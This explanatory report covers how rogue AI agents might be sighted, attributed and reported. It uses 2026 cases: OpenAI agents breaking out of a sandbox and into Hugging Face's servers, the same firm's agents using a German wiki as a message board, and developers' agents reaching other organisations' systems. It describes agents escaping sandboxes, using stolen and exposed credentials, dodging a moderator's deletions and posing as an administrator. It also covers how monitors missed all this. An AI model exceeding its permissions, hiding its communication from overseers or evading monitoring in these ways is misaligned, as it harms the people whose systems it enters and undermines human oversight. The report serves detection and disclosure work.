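# Who could observe rogue AI agents in the wild, and whether they would report it

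## What a sighting is and who could make one

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to take actions as well as produce text. It runs programs, opens web pages, sends messages and buys services to pursue a goal set by a person. Developers are the companies that train these models and usually also run them for customers. In 2026, several developers disclosed that their own agents had done things nobody had told them to do. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 such accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. All of the incidents occurred during training or testing, and about half reached an outside party.

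In those cases the developer ran the agent and could eventually work out what had happened. An agent loose on the internet would leave traces with other parties, each a potential observer: the company renting out a server, the firm processing a payment, the network carrying the traffic, the organisation whose systems the agent enters. A sighting happens when one of them recognises what it has seen as a rogue agent's activity. Others may still not hear of it, because the observer may have a legal duty of secrecy, a commercial reason to keep quiet, or nobody obvious to tell.

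### Rogue, self-sustaining and human-directed agents

A rogue agent takes significant actions that break the rules of its operator (the person or organisation running it) and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. A self-sustaining agent is a rogue agent that also pays for or seizes its own computing power and keeps running without its developer or operator. A human-directed agent carries out a person's orders, even criminal ones, however little supervision it gets.

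Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's test agents got out of a sandbox (a closed environment for testing models) onto the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Those agents were rogue but not self-sustaining, because OpenAI was running them and could shut them down.

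A criminal's automated attack tool is human-directed even when it runs unattended, because a person chose to start the attack. This includes attacks that use AI to automate each stage of an intrusion, which the US National Security Agency has warned about, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

An agent renting its own server could fall under any of the three definitions. It is human-directed if its operator told it to rent the server, and rogue if it did so against the rules and the operator can still stop it. It becomes self-sustaining once it carries on without the operator. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, told Gulf News that a self-sustaining agent either pays for its hosting or runs on hardware whose owner does not know it is there, so nobody is in a position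 to unplug it.

Some people have deliberately built systems that come close to rogue agents. Spore.fun, which *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) discusses, has since 2024 run agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, launch tokens to cover their costs and create successor agents. *OpenLife* (2026) released agents with their own budgets, one of which compiled its essays into a short book and sold a copy to a stranger for $5 on day 85. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes agents that rent servers with bitcoin, though it has tested them only on a replica of the market. None of these agents is rogue, because their makers set them up to do this. But a company renting a server to a Spore.fun agent would hold much the same records as it would for a self-sustaining rogue agent, because it has no access to what anyone instructed the agent to do.

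Some critics reject the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the sandboxes were badly secured. There is evidence for the second claim. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that in 20 of them the environment had let the out-of-scope action take effect. But Misra's point is about causes, while the definition depends on what the operator allowed, not on what the agent wanted. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) raises the harder objection that OpenAI, though it did not expect its agents to enter outside databases, does not appear to have restricted them from doing so. An agent that breaks no rule is not rogue, so the classification depends largely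 on whether unstated limits count as rules.

### What US agencies call a control incident

The US government does count unstated limits. In October 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people would write "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order requires the substitution.

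The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or maintain human oversight. An incident can happen in development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside. It also need not involve hacking, and the agencies mention unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders. An AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, and one event can be both. A "near-miss" stops short of an incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

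"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. In a footnote, the agencies therefore count an action as instructed if it results from instructions an attacker hid in material the agent reads (a prompt injection) or from a hidden trigger someone deliberately built into the model (a backdoor). They do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

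That is a sensible way to sort causes, but it is hard to apply from outside. A company whose server an agent has entered sees the intrusion but not the prompt, and it can rarely tell from its logs whether a planted instruction steered the agent. It usually needs the operator or developer to settle whether a control incident took place. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar counts the exclusion among the document's blind spots for victims. Although his firm sells security to such victims, the difficulty is real.

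### Whether anyone has confirmed a self-sustaining agent

As of the end of November 2026, no public account had confirmed a rogue agent running on its own server. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) could not check its detection methods against real loss-of-control incidents because nobody had confirmed any. Developers' disclosures over the following months changed this only in part. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 9 October 2026) reports that agents had by then broken into systems and out of them, but that full escape remained hypothetical. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 30 November 2026) sorts the year's headlines into four kinds, none of which involves an agent running on its own server: agents exploiting weak containment, misconfigured tests, misplaced trust between a coding tool and its host machine, and a controlled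 study with decoy systems.

Limited capability is part of the explanation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites tests in which models could rent cloud machines and write self-spreading programs but could not complete every step of replication, with identity checks a particular obstacle. That obstacle may be weakening, although a verified bank account is much harder to get than a fake profile. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates AI-driven malware running on seized computing power in a laboratory, but people launched it.

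The other possible explanation is that an event occurred and word of it never came out.

### Five steps from event to public knowledge

For the public to learn what a rogue agent has done, and how it fits with other cases, five things have to happen:

1. The agent's activity leaves a trace in somebody's records.
2. Somebody recognises the trace as the work of a rogue agent. This is the sighting.
3. Somebody attributes it, establishing which model, operator or developer stands behind it.
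4. The observer reports it to an authority or to the public.
5. A clearinghouse, meaning a body that receives reports from many kinds of observer, compares them and passes on what they show together.

A victim may report a break-in before anyone suspects an agent. The report is then grouped with ordinary crimes until someone attributes the break-in to an agent.

One early case passed the first four steps unusually easily. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME, an experimental agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba, took graphics processors meant for its own training, used them to mine cryptocurrency, and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The researchers had not noticed this in training. They learned of it from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which sent alerts about attempts to reach internal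 systems and about traffic that looked like cryptomining. The alerts could just as well have pointed to a human intruder, but the researchers owned the agent, could match the alerts to its behaviour, and wanted to publish. If a stranger had been running ROME on a rented machine, the provider would have had the alerts but could not have matched them to the agent's behaviour.

Traces of an agent's actions can also be hidden or deleted. Bouke treats concealment as a problem of missing data, since an agent that hides its actions from a monitor that only watches oversteps more often than the record shows. According to the TechRadar article, logs are typically kept for 90 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A victim who waits to hear from the developer may therefore have no logs left to examine.

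Some invented figures show how the losses multiply. Suppose that 100 events occur and 60 leave a trace. Observers recognise a fifth of those, which leaves 12. They attribute half, which leaves 6, and report 40% of these:

100 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.4

A clearinghouse would then have two or three reports to compare from a hundred events. The weakest step offers the most room for improvement. If observers reported everything they had attributed, the total would rise from 2.4 to 6; if they recognised every trace, it would rise to 12. Under the same invented rates, if each event independently has a 2.4% chance of being reported, ten real events would produce no reports about 78% of the time, and a hundred would produce none about 9% of the time. Real events would not be independent, and large ones would surely surface more often than small ones. Still, a clean record is weak evidence that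 nothing happened unless one knows the rates.

### Who holds the traces

An agent that keeps itself going has six needs, and different parties keep the records of each.

| What the agent needs | Traces | Who holds them | Why the holder might miss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rental records, bills, heavy processor use | Cloud providers; owners of seized machines | The load resembles legitimate automated work |
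| Model access | A logged request for each reasoning step on a hosted model | The developer or another hosting company; only the machine's owner if the model runs locally | Developers everywhere send similar requests, and some business customers can switch logging off |
| Money | Card and bank payments, cryptocurrency transfers | Banks, payment firms, exchanges; anyone, on a public blockchain | The sums can be small |
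| Accounts | Sign-up details, identity checks, logins, posts | Email, social media, code-hosting and cloud companies | Agents use the same interfaces as people |
| Network | Domain look-ups, connection records | Internet providers, domain-name services, security firms | The agent uses ordinary web protocols |
| Targets | Intrusion logs, altered files, odd messages | The organisations attacked; firms that run honeypots, decoy systems that record attackers | The activity looks like a human intruder's |

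Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day, costing around $75. Few billing departments would question a charge that small.

Their paper is the fullest attempt so far to list what an outsider might detect. The authors, at the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, borrow from open-source intelligence, the craft of drawing conclusions from public information, and propose an international monitoring body to apply it. They distinguish four types of deployment, because each exposes something different:

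- A cloud-hosted enterprise agent runs inside an organisation's own controlled environment. Outsiders see something only after a lapse, such as a misconfigured dashboard, an exposed log file or an employee's use of unapproved tools.
- An agent embedded in a software vendor's product may serve hundreds of clients. The vendor can see across all of them, while an outsider can examine the vendor's general security and any published list of components.
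- A hybrid agent keeps its files and tools on a local machine but sends its reasoning to a hosted model. That produces domain look-ups and connections to the model provider.
- A fully local agent runs a downloaded model on its operator's hardware. Almost nothing shows from outside, apart from faults it introduces into public code and data it leaks.

A self-sustaining agent would most resemble one of the last two, with a rented or seized machine in place of the operator's own.

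Separately, Bollinger and colleagues list twelve observable traces and rate each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

| Observable trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User-published transcripts of manipulative, disobedient or goal-driven AI behaviour | High | High |
| 2. Far more thorough work than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High |
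| 3. Network traffic to companies that host models | Medium | High |
| 4. Plausible explanations that hide the true extent of an agent's operations | Medium | High |
| 5. Unexpected outside connections, or copies spreading across infrastructure | Low; high with regulatory access | High |
| 6. Procurement, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| 7. Public code repositories: commits, leaked keys, vulnerable components | High | Medium |
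| 8. Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| 9. Vendors' security and supply chains | Medium | Medium |
| 10. Statistical fingerprints, such as favoured domain names or cloud providers | Medium | Medium |
| 11. Anomalous chains of decisions, such as non-human routing | Medium | Medium |
| 12. Continuous activity at a pace no human keeps | Medium | Low |

These ratings are informed judgement. The framework is based on a literature review and 14 interviews with anonymous practitioners, four of which informed the chapter on infrastructure, and it was not validated on incidents. The interviewees disagreed. A cybersecurity director called monitoring traffic to model providers the most reliable strategy, while a software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people and advised treating agents as human intruders.

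The first trace on the list has the best support. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 published transcripts and found 698 credible incidents of scheming, such as deceiving users or evading safeguards, between October 2025 and March 2026. Bollinger and colleagues caution that these are anomalies in what systems wrote, not evidence of agents operating on their own. The method also relies on users posting what they saw, and an agent running alone on a rented server may have no users. The fifth trace, copies and connections spreading across infrastructure, fits such an agent far better, but it is the only one of the twelve that Bollinger and colleagues rate low for feasibility unless a regulator can open the records.

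## The German wiki: activity in public that outside researchers found

DseWiki is a publicly editable German-language wiki for software developers. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria, hosts it, though headlines called it a "German website". It had been almost inactive for years when agents run by OpenAI began using it as a message board in May 2026. Anyone with a browser could read their messages, but the public did not hear about the activity for more than three months.

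### From the first posts to the Reuters report

The agents were working on timed research tasks. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes several rounds of questions about figures such as US wages, in which the time allowed for an answer fell from 65 seconds to as little as 13. Later groups of agents got the same questions as earlier ones, so an answer left on a wiki could save a later agent the search. OpenAI had apparently allowed the agents to read the web but not to post on it. Some old wiki software will change a page in response to the kind of request that normally only fetches a page, and the agents used such requests to post.

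*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) takes the main dates from the researchers' report. Agents posted test links on another old wiki on 11 May and started leaving lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week.

The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening, at most about 100 a day, while the agents added around 400. On 19 June one agent posted a warning that the deletions seemed to be alphabetical, and agents began making backup copies with titles that would sort last. They also opened an account with a name almost identical to an administrator's, according to the dpa news agency's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. Posting stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

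*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) points out that the people who found this activity had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, went looking for other agents on the internet after the Hugging Face break-in. They reasoned that agents allowed only to read would look for places where reading leaves something behind. The team asked Kimi K3, a model that OpenAI did not make, what kinds of software might fit, and its answers included early wikis. By late August they had found DseWiki.

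They published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen on 4 September. Reuters had seen it in advance and ran its story the same day, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, in which Seetharaman and Satter also reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI then confirmed on X that the agents were its own.

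News reports disagree about the size of the episode because they count different things. Cornelißen separates the figures:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | Six wikis, 11 May to 2 July, according to the researchers |
| Over 15,000 edits | DseWiki alone, according to Reuters |
| 14,666 edits | The data the researchers published |
| 13,403 edits | The part of that data from DseWiki |

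Some outlets, including ICTbusiness in *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, mistakenly attribute all 18,000 posts to DseWiki. The best summary is that the agents made over 15,000 edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 across all six wikis, though outsiders can check only the two lower figures. On any count, the agents overwhelmed the site, creating about 4,584 pages, while people had written 2,640 on DseWiki since 2001.

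### Who held traces, and what they did with them

The moderator could read the posts, many of them made under names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Nobody has established whether the moderator thought they came from an AI company's agents or were ordinary spam, and deleting them was a reasonable response to either. Reuters could not reach the wiki's operator. No account mentions a report to anyone before September.

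Leitner was better placed to see a pattern, because he provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis. On 4 September he posted a notice on DseWiki's front page saying that it had been a target of heavy AI agent activity and that editing would now require a password. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Leitner preferred not to tell Reuters whether he had contacted the authorities, but said that OpenAI had not been in touch with him.

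The researchers found that 98.5% of the suspicious edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, according to Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*. Microsoft would presumably have known which customer was using those machines, but it had little reason to look. Even the busiest week's 13,000 edits averaged just over one a minute, and each resembled a request to view a page. There is no public sign that Microsoft noticed.

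OpenAI could see more of the agents' activity than anyone else. Willison infers from the agents' posts that their web traffic passed through an OpenAI proxy, a server that relays and filters requests. If so, OpenAI could have logged every edit, and it also had the agents' instructions. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a chronology by Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide. In that chronology, an OpenAI address first visited DseWiki on 21 June, and the posting stopped the next day.

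That date is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, which reported on the first day that nobody had noticed until late August. It also fits poorly with the Reuters account of officials learning "weeks ago". Perhaps some staff found the wiki in June and more senior people heard later, but OpenAI has not said whether that happened.

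OpenAI did give some authorities information. On 31 August it answered a congressional inquiry about Hugging Face with a three-page letter. A footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not name the wiki. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission had also received an incident report about the wiki by 7 September but would not say when it arrived.

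Search engines may also have held copies of the pages, if they had indexed them. But search companies collect pages to rank them and have no particular reason to check whether an agent wrote one, and none has claimed to have noticed. The pages were easy to read but hard to come across, and the people who found them did so because they had a theory about where agents might write.

### How strong the link to OpenAI was

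The researchers first had to show that agents had written the posts. The speed of the edits suggested this, and the posters called themselves and each other agents. The researchers needed four further kinds of evidence to link the agents to OpenAI.

About half of the accounts had names suggesting a connection with the company. The names alone are weak evidence, because anyone can type a name, and someone on this wiki had already imitated an administrator's. The Azure addresses are harder to fake, but they show only that the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, not which customer was using it. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, as do many other companies.

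The content of the posts points to an organisation that tests AI models. Timed, repetitive questions about obscure statistics are typical of developers' evaluations, and few other people would have a use for thousands of answers. An outsider cannot tell from this which developer set the questions, but OpenAI could check whether they were its own by comparing them with its tests.

The visits are the best evidence of the four. The researchers saw OpenAI employees visit the site on 21 June and return repeatedly after the episode. Staff might well have been curious about a stranger's agents using their company's name, but they could not have switched those agents off, so the halt on 22 June suggests that the agents were OpenAI's. That inference rests only on how close the two dates are, and the burst in July means that any shutdown was incomplete or that another group of agents was involved.

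Together, this evidence made a strong circumstantial case, and OpenAI's confirmation settled it. The researchers also had some luck, because the server logs they relied on were public. Most sites keep such logs private, and if these had been deleted after the usual 90 days, the entries for the first posts in May would have been expiring just as the researchers arrived.

### The volunteers who looked for more

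Within hours of the report's release, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing further sites. He had given the published data to an AI agent of his own and told it to search for the same fingerprints, such as odd usernames and recurring phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord, which claimed likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Other people were searching at the same time, and by 10 September there were several tallies:

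| Who counted | Affected sites |
|---|---|
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit | 18 besides those already known |
| DeGraff | 21 |
| Von Arx's group | 23 besides those already known |
| The online list kept by Von Arx's group | 30, including DseWiki |

These counts overlap, so they cannot be added up. Reuters reviewed the work of six investigators or groups and could not verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed that the total was above ten. Over half the entries on the online list are wikis, and most of the rest are link shorteners, which turn long web addresses into short ones.

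DeGraff closely matched the agents' wiki posts to visit records from Vanderbilt University's link shortener. The service has a public statistics page that lists the addresses visitors claim to have come from. One link, created in 2011, had drawn a visit roughly every other day for fifteen years. On 18 June 2026 it drew 54,250 visits. DeGraff found 391 of the addresses listed on its statistics page, word for word, in the agents' wiki posts. That many exact matches could not plausibly be a coincidence, and the date falls in the busiest week on DseWiki.

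The evidence for most of the other finds is weaker. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers found more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa, and close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. A shared topic or a similar username suggests a link, but another developer's agents could conceivably leave the same traces. A hoaxer could also copy them from the data the researchers published, so a match is much stronger evidence if the site can show that the post is older than 4 September.

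Axios reported that, as of 10 September, much of the material lacked independent confirmation and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. That acknowledgement helps attribute other sites that carry exactly the same strings as DseWiki, since it ties those strings to OpenAI. Site owners could have confirmed more from their own logs, but few responded. The University of Toronto, whose link shortener was on several lists, told Reuters it was looking into the matter. Vanderbilt and the owners of the smaller sites did not reply.

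### How OpenAI described it

OpenAI at first said it could not comment on a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it in advance. In a later statement on X, OpenAI classed the "wiki incident" as misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. The company compared the incident to cases it had already disclosed, argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and promised a framework of its own.

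Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called the agents' efforts to tamper with DseWiki a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed this and did not accept that the episode was a security matter. Its position is reasonable for most of the activity, since DseWiki accepted edits from anyone and Reuters described the messages on the other sites as closer to spam than to hacking. But the agents went beyond spam when they searched DseWiki for weaknesses and posed as an administrator.

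The label matters because security teams are used to warning the owner of an affected system, while nobody has a settled practice for misalignment, as OpenAI concedes in its own argument. Leitner had still heard nothing from OpenAI when Reuters spoke to him. Under either label, the agents were rogue if OpenAI had told them only to read, as the researchers concluded it had. Like the Hugging Face agents, they were not self-sustaining.

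Accounts differ on whether anyone inside OpenAI tried to limit the inquiry. Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen an internal investigation. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Willison describes that denial as specific and quite narrow, and it doesn't address what people outside the legal team did. He also doubts that a cover-up would have made sense, since the evidence was already on public websites. OpenAI said it left the wiki out of its Hugging Face report because the two were unrelated.

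By 9 September the company was conducting a broader review, in which it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That does not rule out smaller cases, even many of them.

### What a search of the open web cannot reach

Von Arx acknowledged the limits of the search, telling Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." Her team found agents that wrote in plain language, on pages open to everyone, often under names that pointed to their developer. The volunteers then searched for the same names and phrases, a method much better suited to finding more of the same swarm than to finding a different one.

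The restriction on posting also made these agents easier to find, because it pushed them towards a small class of old and unusual sites. Agents free to open ordinary accounts could leave messages among millions of others on a large platform. They could also use email, private chats or password-protected storage, which outsiders cannot search. An agent working alone may have no reason to leave messages.

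Some agent activity leaves no text for outsiders to find. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened Wikimedia's servers with millions of requests. Wikimedia discovered this itself, as Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*. A volunteer might have come across the edits, but the requests would have appeared only in Wikimedia's server records.

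## Break-ins by developers' own agents: who noticed and who was told

Unlike the wiki posts, a break-in leaves most of its traces in private records, some held by the victim and some by whoever was running the agent. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence about the same intrusion, and about a week passed before they combined it.

### What Hugging Face could tell from its logs

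Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. It uses AI to sort its security alerts, and it noticed the intrusion when several alerts fitted together. Its staff then used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, which started with a malicious dataset and spread over a weekend to several groups of internal servers. The company had also told law enforcement, including the FBI according to The Decoder.

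The victim therefore recognised within days that it was dealing with agents, but not that they were rogue. In its post, it treated them as tools directed by a human attacker, so nobody had yet sighted a rogue agent. It left open whether they ran on a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

The agents' behaviour did not settle the question either, because a careful human intruder might have behaved similarly. Fortune reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, fairly cautiously.

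Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

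On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving login credentials inside OpenAI's research network. Agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym had broken out of their sandbox and were gaining administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems, but nobody had yet connected the activity with Hugging Face.

The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account during its investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

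Attribution needed records from both companies. The server name in the victim's records would not have proved much by itself, because an outside attacker could have been passing through OpenAI's network. The credentials were better evidence, because both companies had independently tied them to an intruder.

OpenAI's discovery also took some luck. The alert of 19 July went off because agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when the Hugging Face intrusion ended, OpenAI would not have had this alert to investigate. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is a fair description of the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face discovered the break-in to its own systems.

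OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Its technical report describes three:

- **Late May.** Agents were leaving each other notes in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use, and had found a way onto the internet through it. An internal team saw some of this.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym agents and found that they were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
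- **5 July.** Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders handling the incident did not grasp what the message board meant. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

Staff noticed something each time, but the people who knew about the message board were apparently not the ones deciding what to do about the crash. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, says they "should have".

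OpenAI also says in the blog post that it had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, it had already improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they might do less well on an unfamiliar incident.

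Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the evidence at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's own investigation was outside its scope, so it does not test the company's account of the missed warnings. OpenAI's lawyers also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, which validated what OpenAI calls key findings.

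### Victims who heard it from the developer

Hugging Face had a security team, and its intruder took thousands of actions in a weekend. Other victims had much less evidence of a break-in.

Several AI developers told CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing, the agency announced on 15 October. None of the organisations had noticed, according to *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* in The Indian Express. The agents had read business records, some containing personal data.

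The agents mostly got in with credentials that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code. This helps to explain why nobody noticed, because a login with a valid password looks like an employee's. CERT-In found that agents rediscovered and reused the same credential in separate operations (quoted by Aryan in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*), and even these repeated visits went unnoticed.

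CERT-In named no companies. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* reports that a senior official later identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic, and said most of the victims were in IT services and finance. In one case, an agent doing research with information from an American company reached sensitive data at an IT firm in Noida, near Delhi, that had once worked for that company. The Noida firm had no obvious reason to suspect the agent's developer, with which it may never have dealt.

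NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that in most cases in other countries, the victims also failed to detect the access. It lists a breach of the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the health insurance scheme, among the best-known cases.

OpenAI has reported the largest number of parties notified. On 25 September it said it was notifying outside parties wherever its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise affected a website, and it had told dozens by then. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI later raised the figure to more than 100 organisations, counting notices sent up to 26 September, and expected to send more. The total covers anything from the use of exposed credentials to wiki pages that somebody had to clean up, so it is not a count of break-ins. OpenAI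 has not said how many of the recipients already knew something was wrong.

Two of Anthropic's cases involved no break-in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

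In July another model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. People also submit incomplete visa forms and false tips, so neither receiving office has much reason to suspect software, let alone a developer's test, unless the sender's details are strange.

### How long it took

The table lists these cases and two others that involve Google and Meta. A dash means that the published accounts used for that row do not give the detail. The disclosure date for Anthropic's first case comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). All dates are in 2026.

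| Developer and incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the victim was told | When the public learned | Did a press report come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Knew of the break-in; learned whose agents on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | No, the victim disclosed it |
| OpenAI: DseWiki | May–July | A moderator, who saw spam | Possibly June | Not by early September | 4 September | Yes, with the researchers' report |
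| OpenAI: over 100 organisations | — | — | — | Up to 26 September | 25 September | In some cases |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July | No |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | — | — | By October | October | No |
| Anthropic: police tip | July | Anthropic | Late September | Early October | October | No |
| Google: three companies | May | — | — | — | About September | — |
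| Meta: one company | — | — | — | — | August | Yes, The Information |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: Indian organisations | — | The developers | — | By 15 October | 15 October | No, CERT-In announced it |

The Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases have the most complete timelines, and in both, most of the delay came before the developer knew. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after their first commands on Hugging Face's servers and told the public a day later. Anthropic took about two months to find the police tip but only a week or two to pass the news on. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would have saved little time in either case, much less than better monitoring would have. In the DseWiki case, by contrast, OpenAI officials knew for weeks before outsiders made it public.

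Google, Meta and Anthropic appear in the table partly because they shared a supplier, so their rows are not fully independent. Tom's Guide reports that the Google and Meta incidents and Anthropic's three break-ins all happened in tests involving one outside firm, Irregular. In each case, a configuration problem had left the models connected to the internet.

The sample also depends on who looked for break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most rows, but both had been reviewing their own tests, and OpenAI also had a public scandal to investigate and volunteers searching for its agents' usernames. A company that never examined its old tests would have no rows. Many of the disclosures came after July, when the Hugging Face case had given every developer a reason to check.

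The table shows only that victims can miss an agent completely, that developers can overlook their own agents for months, and that the first public report sometimes comes from someone else. It cannot show how often any of this happens, or which developer has the best-behaved agents.

### What a developer can see

A developer testing its own agents can observe them better than anyone else. It knows their instructions, which a victim never sees, and can record every command, usually along with the model's written reasoning.

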